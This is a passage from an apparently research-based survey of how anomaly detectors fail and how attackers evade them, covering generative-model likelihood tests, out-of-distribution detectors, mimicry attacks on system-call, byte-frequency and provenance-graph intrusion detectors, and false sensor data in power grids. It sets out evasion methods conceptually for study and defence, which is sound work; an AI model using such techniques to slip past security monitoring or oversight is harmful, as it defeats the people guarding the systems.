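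Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and models trained on clothing photographs also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference partly by the variance of the data. In the 1,000-feature example, shrinking every feature's standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 lowers the average $r^2$ from 1,000 to 640, so nearly all the shrunken inputs have a higher density than nearly all normal ones.

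Nobody designed the house numbers to pass the score. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found the same effect in *WAIC, but Why?* and point out that an attacker can also alter an input on purpose to raise its likelihood. They criticise a proposed defence that adjusts each input to make it more likely before a classifier sees it. If the input came from outside the normal data, the defence raises its likelihood, just as an attacker would.

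### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $p$ is the model's density and $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. To set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew batches from separate normal data and chose a value that about 1% of them exceeded.

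In the 1,000-feature example, $\hat\epsilon$ for a single input is $|r^2-1000|/2$. About 99% of normal inputs score below 58, but the centre scores 500, so the test flags it. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten.

The test failed on other data. With the same Glow model, it flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with more categories. When the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces, it assigned CIFAR photographs almost the same likelihoods as new faces. The photographs had a lower $\hat\epsilon$ than the faces, so no threshold could reliably catch them without also flagging normal data.

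With a different generative model, a PixelCNN trained on photographs of clothing, the typicality test flagged only 1% of batches of letters at every batch size reported. A two-sample test that used the images as well as the model flagged 36% of pairs of letters and 100% of batches of ten. However, it flagged only 27% of batches of ten handwritten digits, while the typicality test flagged all of them. Neither test was better for every kind of anomaly, as one would expect from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

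An attacker can also satisfy the typicality test without producing a typical input. In the 1,000-feature example, an input with one feature at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has an $\hat\epsilon$ of almost exactly zero. No normal input has a feature anywhere near 31.6 standard deviations from its mean, so checking each feature separately would catch this input.

Abnormal inputs can also pass a detector that averages over a batch. If half the inputs have $r^2 = 0$ and the other half have $r^2 = 2000$, the average is 1000 and the batch passes. A test that compares the full distribution of likelihoods would catch this batch.

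### Changing the coordinates changes the anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not solve the problem. They assume that whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how a computer records it. If a reversible formula converts one set of measurements into another, both sets contain the same information, so a detector with unlimited data should give the same result for both.

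Density doesn't obey this principle because it measures probability per unit of space, and a change of coordinates can stretch some regions and squeeze others. If $z = f(x)$ is the new description of an input $x$, its density is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which $f$ stretches space near $x$. Where $f$ stretches space, the density falls.

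Suppose a bank knows the exact distribution of its card payments and wants to flag the 5% with the lowest density. The median payment is 50 euros, and the natural logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the bank records logarithms, it flags payments below about 7 euros and above about 355 euros. If it records euros, it flags payments above about 259 euros and the very few below 1.30 euros. The bank therefore flags a payment of 300 euros only if it records euros, and a payment of 5 euros only if it records logarithms.

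Another change of coordinates removes all differences in density. The bank could replace each amount with the share of payments smaller than it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere and no payment scores as more unusual than another. The typicality test also passes every payment, since each log-density equals the average. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to several features by ranking each feature among cases with the same values of the earlier features.

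They also show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that always stays above some positive number. Keep every feature except the last, $x_D$, and replace that one with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The stretching factor is $p(x)/s(x)$, so dividing the old density $p(x)$ by it gives $s(x)$. A suitable choice of $s$ can therefore make normal inputs look anomalous and anomalies look normal.

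An anomaly can receive the density of a normal input even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance. Many neural networks, for example, map their data to a standard Gaussian. With two or more features, a reversible map can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving that Gaussian unchanged. To build such a map, Le Lan and Dinh convert the data to a uniform distribution and rotate a region so that the two points trade places. The rotation keeps the distribution uniform, and they then reverse the conversion.

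The same problem can arise with ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh built an image from 15,625 random pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with about one in a thousand white. A viewer would see the white pixels as anomalies. But the shades of black also cover a thousand times as much of the colour space as the shades of white, so black and white pixels have equal density. Both the low-density rule and the typicality test flag only a particular dark grey as anomalous.

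Le Lan and Dinh warn that an attacker could use their construction to manipulate a detector without changing its density model. The attacker would have to control how the detector represents its inputs, perhaps through the software that prepares them. Without that control, an attacker can only look for harmful inputs that already have high density in the detector's existing representation.

One remedy is to divide the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution that represents the anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. But the defender has to guess how anomalies are distributed. The low-density rule already assumes that they are spread evenly, but what counts as even depends on the coordinates.

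### The case for badly estimated models

Zhang and colleagues explain the house numbers differently, arguing that Glow's density is wrong. They find it implausible that sampling from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would produce a house number, even with unlimited samples. If they are right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect density model would separate them from the photographs without error.

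They also point to an odd consequence of assuming that the two distributions overlap. Let $p$ be the density of the photographs and $q$ that of the house numbers. An inaccurate model whose density is proportional to $p/q$ would then detect house numbers better than a perfect model of $p$, because it ranks images by the likelihood ratio. Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption of no overlap, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either collection would give every possible image a density above zero.

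Estimation errors can let anomalies through. If normal data form two narrow clusters at $-1$ and $1$, a single bell curve fitted to them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a similar example to argue that we should expect anomalies to get high likelihoods when a model has the wrong form.

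A model of the right form can also accept inputs that don't resemble the data. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, generated artificial data with 100 features from 20 separate Gaussian clusters. They fitted five models, each with the 20 clusters needed to describe the data. After training, each model used only about 12 of its clusters, so the models assigned high density to the empty regions between clusters in the data. Only about 40% of the samples drawn from each model were typical of the true distribution, but the typicality test would accept about 95% of the samples.

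This error arises partly because standard training rewards a model for assigning high density to the training examples but does not directly penalise high density elsewhere. Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and flagging an input if any of them scores it as atypical, since the models tend to make different mistakes.

Choi and colleagues had already tried a related approach on images. They trained five Glow models and scored each input by the average of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance, which penalises inputs on which the models disagree. This score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, although in a simple Gaussian example it still ranked the centre highest. The result fits the estimation-error explanation, but Nalisnick and colleagues reported in their typicality paper that they could not replicate the score's performance.

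*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that models like Glow learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to the training images. However, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, developed a new outlier test and took its success as a sign that the models may be sound even where likelihood tests fail.

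The two explanations are compatible. Better estimation would close the gaps that Laine and Tomlin found, but it would not make the centre of a 1,000-feature Gaussian typical, or determine whether a bank should measure payments in euros or logarithms.

### Deliberate attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested what happens when an attacker alters out-of-distribution inputs to get them past a detector. They studied two detectors that flag an image when a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top-ranked class, is low. One, ODIN, adjusts the image and the classifier's output to make unfamiliar images easier to distinguish from familiar ones. The other, the confidence-calibrated classifier, uses artificial examples in training to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images.

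The researchers set both detectors to a false-positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then took out-of-distribution images from other sources and turned them into adversarial examples by making small changes that raised the classifier's confidence in a randomly chosen class. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8 in one test and 16 in another. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

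This table gives the share of altered images that each detector missed:

| Source of the images | ODIN, change up to 8 | ODIN, change up to 16 | Calibrated, change up to 8 | Calibrated, change up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
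| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Without the alterations, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images from every source, and the calibrated detector caught 83.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 88.3% of those from VOC12. The attack succeeded because the alterations made the classifier confident, and the detectors accepted images on that basis even if they looked nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

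ODIN's low miss rate on random noise depended on the classifier. With a different neural network, nearly all the altered noise images passed. The calibrated detector was harder to evade, and its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the researchers removed the limit on changes. They suspect that the classifier gave their search method little useful information about which pixels to change. If so, images that this method could not find might still pass.

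Sehwag and colleagues also tested a defence. They took a classifier already trained to resist altered CIFAR-10 photographs and added a "background" class for unfamiliar images. After training on 5,000 ImageNet images, including altered versions, the classifier chose the attacker's target class for 7.4% of attacked ImageNet images, down from 44.9%.

These results concern detectors from 2017 and 2018, but more recent work suggests that the weakness remains even when inputs are not deliberately altered. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in training makes a classifier learn features that do not help it distinguish its own classes. They trained one on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector using Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's internal features reached an AUROC of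 only 0.537, because the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats.

Larger classifiers had similar problems. Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear rule to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of other collections. The rule could not separate the harder collections cleanly, even though it learned from labelled examples of both groups, which an ordinary detector would not have. The researchers treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any detector that uses those features, although a more flexible rule might reduce it.

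Detectors based on confidence can also fail because a classifier can assign low confidence to an ambiguous normal photograph and high confidence to a kind of object that was not in its training data. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on known outliers do not remove this mismatch.

An attacker can always submit an unaltered input, so a well-informed attacker can succeed at least as often as the detector errs on ordinary images. The attacker can also choose where the input comes from. When Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector only the features best suited to one outside collection, it became better at detecting inputs from that collection but worse at detecting inputs from others.

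## Attacks that imitate normal activity in computers and control systems

An intruder on a computer has less freedom than someone altering an image, who can change almost any pixel, because the actions that the detector records also have to carry out the attack. Researchers have still rewritten working attacks so that the records look normal, first with the requests that a program makes to its operating system, and later with network packets and the recorded history of a whole machine. In control systems such as power grids and waterworks, an attacker can similarly supply false sensor readings that look normal.

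### Short windows of system calls

A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program, so the sequence of calls is a record of what the program did. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions by learning which short sequences of calls a program makes in normal runs.

*Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) examined stide, the best-known detector of this kind. Stide slides a window of fixed length, often six calls, along the normal data and stores every sequence it finds. In a new run, each window either matches a stored sequence exactly or counts as a mismatch. The anomaly score is the number of mismatches in a recent stretch, such as the last 20 windows. Stide ignores frequency, so a sequence that occurred once in the normal data is as acceptable as one that occurred a thousand times.

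Forrest's group had chosen by trial a window of at least six system calls, because one of their recorded attacks caused no mismatches with shorter windows. Tan and Maxion repeated the experiments and got the same result. They proposed that the shortest sequence in that attack that never occurred in normal runs was six calls long. If so, the minimum of six came from that particular attack, and an attack whose shortest such sequence had seven calls would pass a detector with a window of six.

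An attacker can create such a sequence on purpose. Suppose a detector uses windows of two calls. One normal run contains the calls A, B, C and another contains C, D, E, so the stored pairs are AB, BC, CD and DE. An attack that needs B followed by D produces the unfamiliar pair BD. If C makes no difference to the attack, the attacker can use B, C, D instead. The pairs BC and CD are both familiar, although no normal run contained those three calls in a row. A window of three would catch this version, but the attacker can defeat longer windows in the same way if the normal data contain enough sequences to join.

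Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned this idea into a systematic search. Let $L$ be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and $M$ the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's aim. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

$$L \cap M \neq \varnothing.$$

With windows of six calls, the detector's response to the next call depends only on that call and the previous five. A program can therefore represent $L$ as a network of states, one for each run of five calls, and search it for a sequence that also belongs to $M$. In their experiments the search took less than a second. A defender can run the same search to check whether a detector is vulnerable to a particular attack.

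Wagner and Soto tested the method on pH, a detector related to stide and built by Anil Somayaji and Forrest. pH slows a program down as mismatches accumulate, delaying the next call by $2^m$ units of time when there are $m$ mismatches among the last 128 calls. They trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server.

The published attack made 15 system calls, and the first search found no acceptable way to disguise them because three kinds of call could not be reached by any sequence of familiar windows. The researchers then changed the attack by hand so that it created a hidden administrator account instead of giving the attacker an interactive session. This version did not need those three kinds of call. The search now found a disguised sequence in which eight calls carried out the attack and more than 120 others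 were padding. It caused no mismatches, so pH would have missed it at any threshold.

Every window of six calls in the attack matched the normal data. The detector did not record the calls' arguments, such as which file a program opens, or their return values, which show whether a call succeeded. The attack therefore did not have to match either one, since opening the password file looked the same as opening a harmless library, and a failed call looked the same as a successful one. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) report in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that a detector built by Christopher Kruegel and colleagues to examine arguments catches this attack, because padding calls often have very odd arguments.

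Wagner and Soto checked the disguised sequence against the stored windows but did not run it on a protected machine, and they tested only one attack on one program. Their attacker needs to know most of the stored windows. They thought this realistic because the same software behaves similarly on different machines, but they did not measure how similar the windows are. Their first search failed, which shows that a narrow record of normal behaviour can restrict an attacker. They recommend keeping that record as small and precise as possible, although a smaller record produces more false alarms when legitimate users do something new.

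### Byte frequencies in network traffic

In 2006, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied mimicry to network traffic. Their target was PAYL, a detector that counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet. If $f_i$ is the average frequency of byte value $i$ in normal packets of the same length, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $g_i$ its frequency in the new packet, the anomaly score is

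$$s = \sum_i \frac{|g_i-f_i|}{\sigma_i+k},$$

where the small constant $k$ prevents division by zero. Web requests consist mostly of printable characters, whereas attack code contains many bytes that are rare in such requests. PAYL can therefore recognise an attack it has never seen before, including a polymorphic one, which changes its bytes each time to avoid matching a known signature.

The attacker replaces each byte value in the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, as in a substitution cipher, then adds filler until the byte frequencies match those of normal packets. A short decoding program reverses the replacement on arrival.

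The amount of filler depends on the most overused byte value. If $\hat f_i$ is the frequency of byte value $i$ after the replacement, a perfect match requires the attack code to grow by at least the factor

$$\delta = \max_i \frac{\hat f_i}{f_i}.$$

For example, suppose 100 bytes of disguised code contain 20 copies of a byte value that makes up 10% of normal traffic. If no other value is more overused, then $\delta = 2$, and the attacker has to add 100 bytes of filler without that value so that the 20 copies make up 10% of the total. A good substitution keeps $\delta$ low, so the attack needs less filler and is less likely to attract attention by its size alone.

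Fogla and colleagues collected 15 days of web traffic to a university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days and let the attacker learn from the last day. The attacker's estimate of normal byte frequencies became stable after 8 to 14 packets of a given length. The attacker needed 18 to 40 packets against a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

The attack code was 558 bytes long, and the attacker could spread it over several packets to leave more room for filler in each. This table gives the smallest number of packets that evaded PAYL at each false-positive rate:

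| False-positive rate | 418-byte packets, single bytes | 418-byte packets, pairs | 1,460-byte packets, single bytes | 1,460-byte packets, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A stricter threshold forced the attacker to send more packets but never stopped the attack. Even at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for a busy network, the attacker needed only three large packets. PAYL did catch every attack made with CLET, an existing tool that adds filler without first replacing bytes. In packets of 1,460 bytes, the CLET attacks scored at least 355 on single bytes, above the threshold of 243 that gave a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

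Counting pairs improved detection less than one might expect. Finding a one-for-one substitution that produces only familiar pairs is computationally hard in general, but an approximate method was good enough. Counting pairs gave the attack higher scores, but pair counts also varied more among normal packets, so the detector needed a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

The attack matched the frequencies of bytes or pairs of adjacent bytes, but not the syntax or meaning of a normal request. The 99 bytes that exploited the server's flaw also had to stay at the start of the request. Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that look for executable code or analyse the structure of requests might catch the attack, though they are slower than detectors that count bytes. They also suggest choosing at random which pairs of bytes to count, so the attacker has to guess what to match.

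### Records of which process touched which file

Newer detectors add context by linking events into a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and each edge records an event between two of them, such as a process writing to a file. If a browser saves a file and then runs it, the graph links the new process to the browser and to the website that supplied the file. This seems to make mimicry harder, because harmless actions an attacker adds remain linked to the compromised program.

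In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues found in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* that five such detectors lost most of this context when they reduced the graph to a score. The detectors cut the graph into small neighbourhoods or short paths, then compared a numerical summary of these pieces with summaries of normal data. One detector, Unicorn, looked no more than three steps from any node. If an attacker starts a chain of new processes and performs ordinary activity at the end of it, the pieces around that activity are identical to pieces from normal use.

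The attacker can therefore leave the attack unchanged and add ordinary activity until the summary looks normal. The choice of activity depends on how the detector summarises the graph. StreamSpot gives every piece of the graph equal weight, so a large number of ordinary pieces can outweigh the suspicious ones. Unicorn compares the proportions of different pieces as they change over time, so the attacker has to add pieces in their usual proportions.

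ProvDetector is designed to avoid this dilution by examining only the 20 most unusual paths in the graph. It raises an alarm if at least three of them are unlike the paths in its training data. But a rare path can still occur often enough in the training data to count as normal. The attacker can repeat such a path to fill most of the 20 places and push the attack's paths out of the selection.

Goyal and colleagues tested these methods on two sets of recordings. One, published with StreamSpot, contains 100 runs of the same browser attack. The other contains an intrusion by a professional team in an exercise run by DARPA. The table shows how many ordinary edges they had to add:

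| Detector | What it compares | Edges added, StreamSpot recordings | Edges added, DARPA recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | Sum of all pieces | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | Proportions of pieces over time | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 most unusual paths | 9,000 | 10,000 |

With these additions, every attack evaded every detector. The other two detectors, Pagoda and a graph autoencoder, also missed all 100 attacks in the StreamSpot recordings. Adding 300,000 edges brought an attack in that collection to roughly the size of a normal recording, since the average attack had 28,000 edges and the average recording of normal activity had 295,000. In the DARPA recording, 80,000 edges came to less than 2% of normal activity.

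Combining detectors did not prevent evasion. The researchers ran StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together on the DARPA recording. When they first matched the proportions that Unicorn measures and then added the rare paths for ProvDetector, the added paths changed the proportions and exposed the attack. When they reversed the order, the attack evaded all three detectors.

They also carried out a live attack on a machine whose detectors were trained on visits to two websites. An attacker who could read the machine's logs evaded all three detectors by visiting the same sites. An attacker who knew only that the user had a browser open visited other popular sites instead and also evaded all three. But some of these harmless visits appeared among ProvDetector's 20 most unusual paths, where an analyst might have noticed them.

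The attack depended on knowing how the detectors summarised the graph. A general method for attacking graph classifiers, which learned by trial and error which edges to add, never evaded StreamSpot in seven days. The researchers had to limit the method's memory to make it run on changes of this size.

The 100% success rate covers fewer independent cases than it appears to, because the 100 StreamSpot attacks repeat one attack and the DARPA test used a single intrusion. Goyal and colleagues had to build three of the five detectors themselves because they could not obtain or run the originals. Their versions may differ from what the original developers would have deployed.

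### Detectors that judge each process

All five detectors classified each graph as a whole, so harmless activity in one part could offset an attack in another. Goyal and colleagues suggest that detectors that classify individual nodes or edges may be harder to evade, because activity added elsewhere should have little effect on the malicious process's score. Two detectors from 2026 classify individual nodes.

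Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, check whether each process, file or connection behaves as its name suggests. A neural network turns the behaviour of each node into a point, and the detector learns a centre $\mu_c$ and a radius $R_c$ for every identity $c$, such as the web server nginx. A node at point $z$ passes only if

$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert \le R_c$$

for its own identity and no other identity has a closer centre. If a process called nginx searches through files like the program find, the detector flags it even though both programs are common on the machine. Language models then investigate the flagged nodes and look for related activity that the detector missed.

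An attack adapted to ProvAgent would have to make the hijacked program behave as that program normally does. Adding ordinary browsing elsewhere, which was enough to evade StreamSpot, would not work. However, ProvAgent's features include the relative frequency of each type of operation, such as reading or writing, and an attacker could shift these frequencies by having the hijacked program perform extra harmless operations. The detector can also confuse programs that make similar system calls. Yan and colleagues found that it confused mv, which moves files, with sleep, which does nothing for a set time.

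One of the questions Yan and colleagues set out to answer is whether ProvAgent resists mimicry. A full test would need an attacker who knows the centres and radii it has learned. An attacker who reused additions designed for whole-graph detectors would be much weaker. Their main detection results come from DARPA recordings made before ProvAgent existed, so nobody had adapted those attacks to it. On the recordings from the same exercise and system that Goyal and colleagues used, ProvAgent's first stage flagged 71 of 118 attack nodes and 6,574 of 699,177 normal ones. The false-positive rate was 0.9%, but only about one flag in 94 was correct before the language models investigated.

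*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProvFusion, a detector that scores each node in three ways. The scores measure how unusual the node's attributes are (such as a file path or command), how unusual the structure of its connections is, and how plausible the individual events it takes part in are. ProvFusion then combines these scores in seven ways and takes a vote among the results. The researchers had compared an earlier detector that focuses on nodes with one that focuses on edges, and found that no attack node received a high score from both. An attacker who disguises one aspect of a process may therefore still leave signs in another.

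On six sets of DARPA recordings, ProvFusion flagged an average of 24.8 attack nodes and 6.2 normal ones, and detected 13 of 14 attacks. The second-best method averaged 7.2 attack nodes and 136.5 normal ones. As with ProvAgent, the attacks took place before the detector existed, so they were not adapted to it. Some used common system calls to blend in, and Yang and colleagues point out that detectors focused on edges can miss such attacks. But an attacker who knew ProvFusion's three scores could try to lower them all together, as Goyal and colleagues did with their three detectors.

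### The objection from false alarms and coverage

Inoue and Somayaji argue that research on mimicry drew attention away from more practical problems. They accept that mimicry can sometimes be a serious threat, but consider it no more important than false alarms and the range of attacks a detector covers. Since no detector can be best at everything, they expect a focus on mimicry to make detectors worse in these other respects.

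One response to mimicry was to record more about each system call, such as its arguments or the chain of functions that led to it. An attacker then has more to match, but normal activity also varies in more ways. The detector needs more training to cover all the legitimate combinations, and it raises false alarms on those not yet covered. Axelsson calculated that when intrusions are rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate can make almost every alarm false.

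Another response was to work out a program's permitted behaviour from its code instead of observing it in use. Such a detector raises virtually no false alarms, because it accepts every path the program can legitimately take. It also rules out many disguised sequences. But it can't detect an attack that uses the program's existing code, such as a back door hidden by a developer, because it treats that code as permitted. A detector trained on normal use can flag the back door if nobody has taken that path before.

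Inoue and Somayaji support this with the attacks from Forrest's original tests. Most exploited programming errors and dangerous features that were already present, without bringing in new code. One made a mail program follow a misleading link and overwrite another file. Only one attack could reasonably have used mimicry, and it was also the only one that a detector based on the program's code could reasonably have caught.

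However, the writers of those attacks had no reason to evade an anomaly detector, so the sample provides little evidence of what attackers would do once such detectors were common. Wagner and Soto expected attackers to add disguises to their tools if a detector became popular. They noticed that the attack they studied already included steps to escape a common security restriction, whether or not the target used that restriction. Somayaji also had a stake in the question, since he had helped build the detector that Wagner and Soto evaded.

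An attacker doesn't need mimicry if the detector raises so many false alarms that operators switch it off. Inoue and Somayaji recommend combining several simple detectors that learn different aspects of behaviour, each tuned to raise few false alarms. The later experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that a combination can still fail against an attacker who accounts for every detector in it.

### False readings that agree with one another

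Operators of power grids, pipelines and waterworks rely on sensors to know the state of their equipment. They usually install more sensors than they need, so that they can spot a faulty one by comparing it with the rest. The control system estimates the state that best fits all the readings and raises an alarm if the differences between the readings and this estimate, called residuals, are too large.

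Suppose two equally accurate sensors measure a pressure of 10, and both read 10. The best estimate is the average of the readings. If an attacker adds $(2,0)$ to the readings, they become 12 and 10. The estimate is now 11, and the residuals are 1 and $-1$, which reveal a problem. If the attacker adds $(2,2)$ instead, both sensors read 12. The estimate is 12 and both residuals are zero, although the estimate is wrong by 2.

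The change $(2,0)$ is the sum of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first part moves the estimate by 1 and leaves no residual, while the second leaves a residual and does not affect the estimate. The residual check therefore detects disagreement between sensors but misses an error that they share.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter gave the general condition for power grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Write the unknown state as $x$, the readings as $z$, and the random errors as $e$, so that $z = Hx + e$. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state. For equally accurate sensors, the estimate and the residuals are

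$$\hat x = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top z, \qquad r = z - H\hat x.$$

Now the attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings. The residuals stay exactly the same if and only if, for some vector $c$,

$$a = Hc.$$

Adding $Hc$ changes the estimate from $\hat x$ to $\hat x + c$, so the new residuals are

$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x = r.$$

In the example, $H$ is a column of two ones, and $c = 2$ gives $a = (2,2)$. The attack doesn't change the residuals, even when the measurements contain random errors, so no threshold on the residuals can detect it. The attacker has to know $H$ and control every sensor whose entry in $Hc$ is not zero.

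Protecting enough sensors prevents the attack. If the attacker can't change a sensor, the matching entry of $a$ has to be zero, which restricts the choice of $c$. In the example, protecting either sensor forces $c$ to be zero, because any false reading on the other causes a disagreement.

It matters which sensors the operator protects, as well as how many. Suppose a system has two unknown flows, and three sensors measure the first flow, the second flow and their total. If the operator protects only the sensor for the total, the attacker can still add $(2,-2,0)$ to the readings. The two false readings cancel in the total, so no residual changes. Protecting any two of the three sensors prevents this, because two correct readings determine both flows. In general, the protected sensors must be enough to determine the whole state on their own. An attack that changes no residual must then leave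 their readings unchanged, which is possible only if $c = 0$.

The condition is exact only for linear systems. In a real power grid, many readings depend nonlinearly on the grid's state, so a change calculated from a linear approximation leaves some residual. The attacker can reduce this residual with a better model, but then also needs an accurate estimate of the current state.

Many industrial plants have no written equations for every sensor, so engineers can instead train an autoencoder on normal readings and flag moments when it reconstructs the readings badly. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Alessandro Erba, Riccardo Taormina and colleagues used two datasets from water distribution systems to test how an attacker could hide from such detectors. Their attacker was already disrupting the physical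 process and tried to conceal this by falsifying some of the readings.

A simple way to hide an attack is to replay sensor readings recorded during normal operation. This works if the attacker can replace all the readings, but when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of them, it performed badly and even increased the number of alarms. Each replayed value was normal by itself but didn't fit the live values from the other sensors, much as the input $(1.5,-1.5)$ passed a check on each feature separately but failed a check on both together.

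The researchers therefore designed two attacks that take these relations into account. In one, the attacker can query the detector and searches for changes that lower its anomaly score. In the other, the attacker has no access to the detector and trains a separate autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into ones that look normal. On one of the water systems, falsifying 4 of 82 readings reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12%. The attacker only had to bring the reconstruction error below the threshold, which did not require matching normal data on every sensor.

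The attack that needed no access to the detector also worked against detectors built on other kinds of neural network. Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, so the method does not depend on editing recorded data.

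## Adversarial examples and poisoned data that pass statistical tests

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings has to preserve the relations between them. Someone who alters an image to fool a classifier may face a similar problem, because changes too small for a person to see can still disturb regularities among the pixels. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) hypothesized in *When Not to Classify* that a machine can detect such changes even when people can't. They also explained why detecting an attack can matter more than labeling the image correctly. If the attacker supplied the image, nobody else needs to know what it shows. But an operator who detects the attack can block the attacker, and a self-driving car that detects one can pull over and wait for instructions.

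### The hypothesis that adversarial examples are outliers

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the data on which a classifier works well. If altered images of a class had the same distribution as the training images of that class, the classifier would label them correctly.

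A lower limit on total variation distance (TV) supports this argument. If a classifier errs on 1% of ordinary images, the inputs of an attacker who fools it every time have a TV of at least 0.99 from normal data. However, a detector could use that difference only by recognising which images the classifier gets wrong, and a detector that could do this would almost be a better classifier itself. The hypothesis is useful only if simpler statistics also reveal the difference.

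Grosse and colleagues tried the maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample statistic that compares two batches using the function whose average differs most between them. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the discrepancy would be by chance, and flagged a batch if a value that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They counted an attack as reliably detected at a given batch size only if the test flagged all 200 random batches.

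The data were handwritten digits from MNIST, features of Android applications, and medical measurements from blood serum. For most combinations of data and attack, the test could detect adversarial examples in batches of 50, and it correctly passed about 95% of batches of ordinary data. Testing each class separately reduced the number of examples needed from 50 to 10 in some cases.

The exceptions were attacks that changed few pixels. The test needed batches of 100 to reliably detect an attack that altered about 20 pixels of each digit. Another attack, aimed at a kind of classifier called a decision tree, altered one pixel on average, and the test failed to detect it even with batches of 500. The digits altered by this attack had a discrepancy from the training data of 0.1, about the same as the 0.105 for unaltered digits, while those from an attack that changed whole images had a discrepancy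 of 0.603. The test may have been responding to the size of the changes rather than to anything that all adversarial examples share.

A batch test also can't identify which inputs an attacker has altered. To find them, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On images of digits, the new class caught more than 99% of the examples from an attack that changes the whole image and 84% of those from the attack that changes selected pixels.

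### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including both of these. They used a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label. They first ran the attack without accounting for the detectors, and six of the ten still performed much worse than their designers had reported. The maximum mean discrepancy test did not flag a batch of 100 adversarial examples, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs it failed even with 10,000.

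They then designed adaptive attacks by adding a penalty for detection to the search. One detector estimated the density of an image's features in the last hidden layer of the network and flagged low values. If $K(x')$ is that density for the altered image $x'$, the attacker minimises

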